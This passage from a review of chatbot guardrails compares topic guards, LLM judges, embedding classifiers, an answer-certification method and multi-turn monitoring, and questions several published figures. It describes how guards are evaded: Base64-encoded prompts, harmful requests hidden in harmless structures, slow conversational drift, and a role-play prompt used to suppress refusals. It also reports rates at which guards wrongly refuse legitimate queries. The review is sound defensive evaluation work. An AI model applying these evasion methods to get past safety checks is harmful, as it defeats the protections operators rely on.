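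Other successors accept rules about things other than topic. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) tested guards on rules an operator might write, such as a ban on financial or tax advice. WildGuard, a harm guard with fixed categories, had an average F1 of 0.83 on standard safety tests but only 0.60 on a set that included those bans. A Llama model fine-tuned on WildGuard's training data reached 0.87, and 0.88 when it wrote out its reasoning before deciding. The reasoning helped more on a second set of custom rules, where it raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.88. The paper also proposes adding off-topic dialogues to the training data so that guards adapt better to such rules.

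In October 2026, the bank Capital One published a guard model that decides for each rule whether to write out its reasoning. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other guards on rules that were not in its training data. All the figures below come from that paper.

| Guard | F1 on new rules | F1 on XSTest | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 0.8 |
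| WildGuard | 77.5 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 71.2 | 60.2 | 1.3 |
| SafeGuard 20B, low reasoning | 86.7 | 89.4 | 8.1 |
| SafeGuard 20B, high reasoning | 77.7 | 83.0 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 88.2 | 90.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model with a prompt | 88.8 | 94.5 | 3.9 |

XSTest mixes dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so guards that react to alarming words score lower. However, the F1 scores do not show how many harmless questions each guard blocked.

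The fixed-list guards did worst on new rules. But Gemma 4, a general model not specially trained as a guard, scored slightly higher than AdaGuard on both tests and took about half as long. AdaGuard is smaller, so it may still be cheaper to run. The new rules came from public safety datasets, with labels from language models, so the test is a better measure of how well guards adapt to new kinds of harm than of how well they keep a chatbot on its subject.

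Topic guards usually give one verdict per message or reply. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) note in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that this also holds for newer methods that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text.

### LLM judges for Singapore's public chatbots

Le and colleagues, from the same Singapore agency as Chua and colleagues, studied LLM judges that look for overrides and harmful requests but do not enforce scope. The test set, described earlier, contains 159 generated attacks and 770 legitimate queries from real users.

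The judge reads the whole conversation. It is prompted to set aside any fictional, academic or technical setting and identify the underlying request. It then assigns the request to a category, such as an ordinary work instruction or an attempt to bypass safety rules, and estimates the potential harm. It must draft a verdict, write down how that verdict might be wrong, and then give a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence.

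In the next table, the numbers of queries were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 159 | Legitimate queries refused, of 770 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a small classifier | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 86 | 74 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 | 30 | 1.5 |
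| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 129 | 29 | 1.4 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 143 | 42 | 1.9 |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 146 | 37 | 2.0 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 132 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 28 | 5.9 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 59 | 767 | 0.6 |

The small classifiers are fast but miss most of these attacks, and ProtectAI's also refuses 17% of legitimate queries. The judges catch 79% to 92% of attacks and refuse 0.4% to 5.5% of legitimate queries, but they take a second or more per message, which users may notice. The times are not strictly comparable, because the researchers ran some of the guards on a laptop and called the other models over the internet.

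If 2% of 10,000 queries were attacks, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which the agency chose for live use, would catch about 174 of the 200 attacks and refuse about 380 legitimate queries. GPT-5.1 would catch about 157 attacks and refuse about 38 legitimate queries. Roughly 31% of the queries Gemini refused would be attacks, compared with 80% for GPT-5.1. Both should refuse fewer legitimate queries in practice, because Le and colleagues picked unusually suspicious-looking ones for the test.

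The guards from other developers were tested independently, but the comparison may favour the judges. The judge's prompt instructs it to disregard fictional and academic settings, which many of the test attacks use, and to accept assertive work instructions, which are the main trap among the legitimate queries. The prompt's writer evidently knew what kinds of query the test would contain. The judges' advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard, the best specialised model, is also less clear than Le and colleagues suggest. Even the fastest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, beats it on F1, as they point out, but that judge refused 14 more legitimate queries while catching 12 more attacks, and it took nearly three times as long. GPT-5 mini is better evidence for judges, because it caught 15 more attacks than gpt-oss-safeguard with the same number of false refusals.

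The figures for Amazon's guard are hard to believe. A service that blocked 767 of 770 legitimate queries would be unusable, and it would be strange for it to let 100 of 159 attacks through. If its verdicts were accidentally swapped, it actually caught 100 attacks and refused three legitimate queries, which would be quite good. That is only a guess, but the published figures are too doubtful to support Le and colleagues' conclusion that their judges outperform Amazon's guard.

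Le and colleagues' prompt gave a higher F1 with every model than the one in OpenAI Guardrails, a software package which prompts the judge for a verdict directly. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case, perhaps because Le and colleagues' prompt already has the judge work through the decision in steps. SafeGuard also did worse with more reasoning in the Capital One comparison, so giving a judge more time to reason may not improve its performance.

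Combining judges helped only a little. Le and colleagues compared a weighted sum of the judges' scores with a threshold. They chose the weights on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. GPT-5.1 alone had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to that pair raised it to 0.901. This trio made about seven fewer errors in 929 queries than GPT-5.1 alone, and the gain is probably partly due to luck because the trio was the best of ten. Six of the ten pairs did worse than their better member alone, and every group of four did worse than the best trio within it.

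The judges' detection rates also apply only to attacks generated by a language model. When GPT-4o judged the real 4chan messages, it let through about 40%, but that was a different task with doubtful labels.

### Fast guards based on embeddings

Because LLM judges add delay, some researchers have returned to embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that computes an embedding of each prompt with a 33-million-parameter model. A simple classifier then uses the embedding to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the guard blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

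The best of seven classifiers caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the developers' main test. It took about 50 to 70 milliseconds on average, including overheads. That is at least 20 times faster than any of the Singapore judges, although one request in a hundred took more than 460 milliseconds. The 37.6 milliseconds given alongside the 95.9% in the abstract is the time for a different classifier, without overheads.

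The guard is weak against disguised text. When Ahmed and colleagues encoded 100 harmful prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, the classifier caught only 7%. The embedding of an encoded prompt resembles that of a harmless one, so they added a step that finds and decodes such text before computing the embedding. Detection rose to 100%. The step works only for encodings the developers thought of, and Ahmed and colleagues report no results for any others.

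The guard caught none of 60 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without refusing any of 2,000 harmless prompts, but their figures conflict. They say nearly all of the 60 scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. They also say no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, yet the classifier's published precision implies that it blocked more than 100 of the 2,000 at the much higher threshold of 0.25. It is therefore unclear whether a lower threshold would catch these prompts, or how many legitimate users it would turn away.

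Reflex-Guard would make a poor topic guard because its harmless training prompts include requests for coding help and creative writing. The classifier has therefore learned to accept the kind of query that a domain-restricted chatbot should decline.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts and real queries

The most worrying independent result is that guard models can be much less accurate on prompts their developers could not have seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares harm guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at about six percentage points.

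Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, or on others very like them. The new prompts may also be harder, but that alone would not explain why one guard's drop was nine times as large as another's. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point across seven versions of its instructions, so this stability does not protect against unfamiliar attacks. An attacker who studies a particular guard and adapts to it would probably succeed more often than scores on any fixed set of prompts suggest. Sreedhar and colleagues found that carefully written distractors could trick even models trained to resist them.

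Another comparison, *Poly-Guard* (2025), tests guards on requests that break, or only seem to break, rules from policy documents. On three financial policies, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails caught 40% to 47% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flagged 9% to 16% of the permitted ones. This is another reason to doubt Le and colleagues' figure of 767 of 770, although the service may have had different settings in this test. LLM Guard caught 64% to 80% of the forbidden requests and flagged no permitted ones. When the requests were part of a conversation, LLM Guard caught only 48% to 62%, while Amazon's detection rates stayed about the same.

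Neither comparison measures whether a guard can recognise an off-topic query. The best evidence on that comes from *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026). Researchers at the bank JPMorgan tested their own topic guard on 200 real queries to a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. People had labelled 154 of the queries acceptable and 46 off topic.

Lakara and colleagues trained the guard, a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, on 250 real queries and 250 off-topic queries generated by a language model. To make the generated queries realistic, they had a second model try to distinguish them from real ones and explain its judgments. A third model used those explanations to improve the first model's prompt.

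Lakara and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for acceptable and off-topic queries. The last two columns below are estimates from those figures and could be off by one or two queries.

| Topic check | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Off-topic caught, of 46 | Acceptable refused, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence guard | 76% | 0.66 | About 22 | About 24 |
| Same model, trained on less realistic queries | 73% | 0.45 | About 2 | About 10 |
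| GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge | 72% | 0.45 | About 2 | About 12 |
| Same model, untrained | 77% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepting everything | 77% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The Fence guard is the only one of these that detected a useful number of off-topic queries, but it missed about half of them, and about half of its refusals were wrong. Accepting every query would have been slightly more accurate. These results are far below the 99% that Chua and colleagues measured on generated prompts, although the two guards have never been tested on the same queries.

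GPT-5.2 recognised only two of 46 off-topic queries, which probably reflects the prompt more than the model. To avoid favouring either side, the researchers had another language model write the judge's prompt and didn't improve it by hand. Since a current model missed so many queries, the prompt probably described the subject too vaguely. Real off-topic queries may also be close to the chatbot's own subject, such as questions about another of the bank's products, and then a judge needs to know exactly which questions the operator considers off-topic.

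The same team used the same method to train an override guard for a financial-report search tool. On 581 real queries, 114 of which people had labelled unsafe, it reached 95% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.92. GPT-5.2 caught most of the unsafe queries but also refused about a quarter of the safe ones. The override guard had twice as many training examples as the off-topic guard, which may partly explain its better result. Another possible reason is that override attempts are similar across chatbots, whereas a query that is off-topic for one chatbot can be an ordinary question for another.

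## What can be done once a query gets past the input check?

None of the input checks described in the previous sections stops every unwanted query. An operator can also check the chatbot's answer before the user receives it, monitor the conversation as a whole, and choose how to reply when something looks wrong. These measures deserve more effort when a missed query would do more harm.

### What a miss costs

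Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o answer all 300 queries in their balanced VIRA test, using the three best-matching VIRA questions and their replies as source material. Two people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and for scientific and medical correctness. In a smaller test on substance use, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75 in-scope and 75 out-of-scope queries. The table gives the average human ratings.

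| Subject | Rating | In-scope queries | Out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 |
| Substance use | Relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 |
| Substance use | Correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 |

Relevance fell significantly for both subjects, but the differences in correctness could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that out-of-scope queries mainly make answers less relevant rather than less accurate.

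The conclusion about accuracy is uncertain. When GPT-4o judged its own substance-use answers, correctness fell significantly, from 4.84 to 4.41. It also found a significant drop for COVID-19, from 4.75 to 4.47, but this was no longer significant after the researchers excluded 18 answers that could not be assessed scientifically. Human raters found no significant drop with or without those answers.

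The two scales also miss some kinds of harm. The judge's prompt for correctness contained only the answer, so a true statement about vaccines could score 5 even if it was irrelevant to the question. Relevance scores are hard to interpret for hostile queries, because a highly relevant answer may be what the attacker wanted, and a polite refusal might score badly.

The main problem is that the researchers had told GPT-4o not to refuse. To get as many answers as possible to rate, they used a role-play prompt known for suppressing refusals, and GPT-4o answered 281 of the 300 queries. They retried the other 19 up to ten times with a second prompt, which instructed the model to guess if the source material lacked the answer. GPT-4o then answered 16 of these and refused the last three every time. A normally configured chatbot might have declined many of the 4chan messages, so the study provides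 little evidence of how much harm a missed query would do in ordinary use. It is also weak evidence for the researchers' claim that toxic queries can get past a model's own safeguards, since their prompts had weakened those safeguards.

### Checking the answer

Users can disguise an off-topic request in many ways, but a useful answer to it usually has to contain off-topic text. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that uses this to limit any prompt's ability to elicit off-topic answers. VALID adds a small "guide" model trained only on text from the chatbot's subject. The guide never receives the user's message, so the message cannot manipulate it directly.

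1. The main model writes a candidate answer *y* to the user's prompt *x*.
2. The system computes the probability that each model gives to this exact text, *L*(*y*|*x*) for the main model and *G*(*y*) for the guide.
3. It accepts the answer if log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, where *N* is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *k* controls how strict the check is.
4. If it rejects the answer, the main model tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the chatbot declines.

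The system therefore rejects text to which the main model assigns a much higher probability than the guide does. The threshold grows with *N* because even a small difference per token compounds over a long answer.

Emde and colleagues call a system certified at ε for an answer *y* if no prompt can make it produce *y* with a probability above ε. A domain certificate at ε requires this for every answer in a set of forbidden ones. They prove that for every prompt *x*, the probability of the complete system *M* producing *y* has an upper bound:

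*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The bound holds because a prompt that makes the main model very likely to write *y* also raises the ratio in step 3, so the system rejects *y*. If the ratio is low enough to pass, *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and the main model has only *T* attempts.

The table shows this calculation for two ten-token answers, with *k* = 2 and one attempt. The per-token probabilities come from an example by Emde and colleagues.

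| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Upper bound for any prompt | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

The main model would write the on-topic answer with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, because there are so many other ways to phrase it. The bound for that answer is well above this, so it does not restrict the model. For the off-topic answer, no prompt can raise the probability above about 1 in 100 trillion. The protection is weaker for short answers. With the same probabilities per token, the bound for a three-token off-topic answer is about 6 in 100,000.

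Each bound limits the chance of one exact wording, not the chance of getting any off-topic answer. Suppose each of the ten tokens has 30 suitable choices, which makes about 600 trillion off-topic answers. Their bounds add up to about 6, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the total in practice. They instead take the highest bound among a finite set of test answers, so the certificate covers only those answers.

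### What a guarantee costs in tests

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The guide model had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical question-answer pairs. They took the off-topic answers from a general question-answering dataset, excluding its medical categories.

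At the best threshold, the check rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. With a stricter threshold that rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of off-topic answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests.

A domain certificate requires rejecting more legitimate answers because it depends on the off-topic answer with the highest bound. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of legitimate medical answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions, the main model scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. With the check, a question counts as correct if the main model picks the right option and the check accepts the reference answer, so these scores do not measure the quality of the answers a user would receive.

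Emde and colleagues describe an operator who handles ten requests a second and would tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹, which is close to the strict end of that range. This may not be strict enough, because ε limits each forbidden answer separately. If the test set contained 1,000 of them, the guarantee would allow up to about 300 forbidden answers a year in total.

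The off-topic answers in these tests were on clearly different subjects. If a user asked a vaccine chatbot a vaccine question that its documents do not cover, the reply would probably resemble ordinary vaccine text, and the guide would give it a high probability. The check is therefore better suited to detecting a change of subject than an answer the documents do not support.

Emde and colleagues discuss several other limits:

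- The guide judges the answer without the question. "Once a year" is a sensible reply about when a tax report is due, so the system might also accept it as a reply to someone asking how often to shower. Training the main model to restate the question in its answer would help.
- A small guide may not distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as one stating that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and one stating that it is not. The check can keep a chatbot on its subject but cannot make its answers true.
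- An attacker might get the main model to include text that the guide finds likely, to help an off-topic answer pass. Emde and colleagues consider this difficult, since the attacker cannot see the guide's scores.
- The operator has to train and run the guide and pay for repeated attempts. Allowing more attempts gives legitimate users more answers but weakens the bound in proportion.

The method also needs the main model's probabilities for every token, so an operator cannot use it with a commercial model that does not provide them.

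### Monitoring the whole conversation

A detector has to combine evidence from several messages to catch gradual drift. CivicShield, Patil's proposed design for government chatbots, does this as part of a seven-layer system. Patil simulated four of the layers on 716 attacks and 720 legitimate queries or conversations.

| Layer | What it does | Attacks that only this layer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access control | Verifies the operator's instructions and limits what each session can reach | Not simulated |
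| 2. Pattern filter | Decodes obscured text and looks for known attack phrases | 1.1% |
| 3. Semantic filter | Compares embeddings with hostile and legitimate examples | 43.6% |
| 4. Conversation tracker | Keeps a running risk score | 0.3% |
| 5. Anomaly detector | Looks for unusual conversation statistics | 0.1% |
| 6. Model comparison | Checks risky answers with several different models | Not simulated |
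| 7. Human review | Passes serious or uncertain cases to staff | Not simulated |

The shares for layers 4 and 5 are small partly because only 90 of the 716 attacks in the test had more than one message.

The conversation tracker adds to its risk score after each suspicious message:

increase = 0.4 × topic drift × hostility + 0.2 × escalation + 0.15 if the message contains a manipulation attempt + 0.03 × number of manipulation attempts so far

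Suppose every message has a drift of 0.5, a hostility score of 0.4 and an escalation score of 0.3, with no manipulation attempts. Each message adds 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, so the total reaches 0.56 after four messages and exceeds the blocking threshold of 0.5. Clearly harmless messages lower the total slightly, so a single odd question does not count against a user indefinitely.

The system flagged all 40 simulated attacks that escalated step by step and all 30 that drifted slowly. The escalating attacks averaged 11.6 messages, with the harmful request between messages 9 and 12. The system flagged them before that request, at message 4.8 on average. The slow attacks averaged 20.6 messages, and the system flagged them at message 11.7 on average.

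These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The anomaly detector flags a conversation if any of six statistics, including the number of messages, is more than two standard deviations above the average for the 150 legitimate conversations. The legitimate conversations had 3 to 10 messages and the slow attacks had 18 to 25, so length alone would have flagged every slow attack.

The tracker's results are more convincing, because it flagged all 70 of these attacks and only one of the 150 legitimate conversations. But Patil wrote the attacks, and the slow ones moved towards the language of computer security, which the semantic filter's hostile examples also use. None drifted to a harmless subject the way the earlier example moves from vaccines to tattoo designs, so the simulation does not measure how well the tracker enforces scope. Patil also acknowledges that a patient attacker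 who starts with many harmless messages might stay below the thresholds.

The four layers together missed 194 of 716 attacks (27.1%). Most of these were single harmful requests from public collections, and detection depended heavily on the wording of the request. In one collection, the system flagged all ten requests about hacking but only two of ten about harassment.

An attack that gets past the input check can still fail if the chatbot's own model refuses to answer it. Patil sent 30 of the 194 missed attacks to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and it refused four. At that rate, about 23.5% of all the attacks would have got past both the layers and the model. A model with better safety training would probably refuse more.

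### Do the layers fail independently?

If layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Patil estimates that an escalating attack would get past layers 3, 4, 5 and 7 with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. The product is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Patil based these probabilities on the literature and did not measure them.

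Patil recognises that the layers may share weaknesses and adjusts the result with a formula:

*P* = *P*(independent)^(1 − ρ) × *P*(weakest layer)^ρ

Here ρ is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the layers always fail together. For ρ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives attack success rates of about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. The published table lists 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, so at least some of those figures must come from another calculation. If the layers always failed together, the attack would succeed 30% of the time, as it would against the semantic filter alone.

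The simulation suggests that some layers fail together. On 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, the semantic filter flagged about 295 and missed 121. The anomaly detector flagged about 17% of all the requests, so it would have caught about 20 of those 121 if the two layers had failed independently, but it caught only one. This is unsurprising because three of the anomaly detector's six statistics come from the semantic filter's hostility scores.

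False refusals combine in the opposite way. If each layer can block a query and the layers make independent errors, the total false refusal rate is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ)

Patil estimates rates of 0.5% to 3.5% for the five layers that would make such errors, for a total of 7.8%. To reduce this, CivicShield blocks a query only when there is enough supporting evidence and otherwise flags it for closer monitoring. Patil estimates that this would lower the total to 2.6%.

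The simulation's headline detection rate of 72.9% counts flags, but its "effective" false positive rate of 2.9% counts blocks. The table shows flags and blocks separately.

| | Flagged or blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| All legitimate queries and conversations | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Legitimate conversations with several messages | 14.0% | 14.0% |

All the wrongful blocks were of conversations with several messages. The system blocked 21 of these 150 conversations, 16 flagged by the anomaly detector and five by the semantic filter. The two layers flagged almost all the same HarmBench attacks but none of the same legitimate conversations, so using both added false alarms while catching few extra attacks. At this false-alarm rate, if 2% of conversations were attacks and the system blocked every one, only about one block in eight would be justified.

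Patil argues that the flag rate matters more than the block rate because flagged queries also go to the model comparison and human review. That may be right for a complete system, but the simulation did not include those layers, and some of the human review would happen after the chatbot had answered.

An operator could instead combine an input guard, which classifies the user's message, with VALID, whose guide model scores only the answer. A disguised message that gets past the guard would not directly affect the guide model's score. The main model's score depends on the message, but VALID's upper bound holds for any message. Neither Patil nor Emde and colleagues tested this combination.

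### Choosing the reply

The operator also has to decide what the chatbot does when a check flags a possible problem. The options differ mainly in how much they inconvenience legitimate users and how useful they are to attackers.

| Reply | Best suited to | Cost to a legitimate user | Drawback with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Clearly harmful requests and repeated attacks | The user gets no help | The attacker can reword the request and try again |
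| Redirect to another service | Honest questions outside the subject | Small if the link or number is useful | Few, since the chatbot gives little away |
| Ask for clarification | Ambiguous queries and uncertain detectors | One more message | Hints about wording may help the next attempt |
| Hand over to a person | Serious problems and repeated misunderstandings | Waiting | Attackers can take up staff time |

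Patil recommends "soft blocks", where the chatbot declines but offers a human agent, a callback or help rewording the question. This seems sensible given how many refusals in this report's examples were wrong. Soft blocks are especially important for people who write in unusual ways, such as non-native speakers and users with cognitive disabilities, because Patil expects anomaly detectors to flag them more often. But advice on rewording also helps attackers, and Patil notes that patterns of refusals and delays can reveal the system's limits. An operator could give such advice when a query seems off topic and withhold it when a guard has detected an override.

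Some flagged messages, such as worries about microchips or the mixed requests that Liu and colleagues tested, should still get at least a partial answer.

Handing every refused query to a person would take a lot of staff time. The detector in the first section's worked example refused 680 of 10,000 queries. At five minutes each, these would take about 57 hours, most of it spent on users who should not have been refused. The chatbot could first ask a clarifying question, as VIRA does with its menu of the three closest topics. Many legitimate users could then find their answer without staff help, and the chatbot would hand over only those whose concern was not on the menu.
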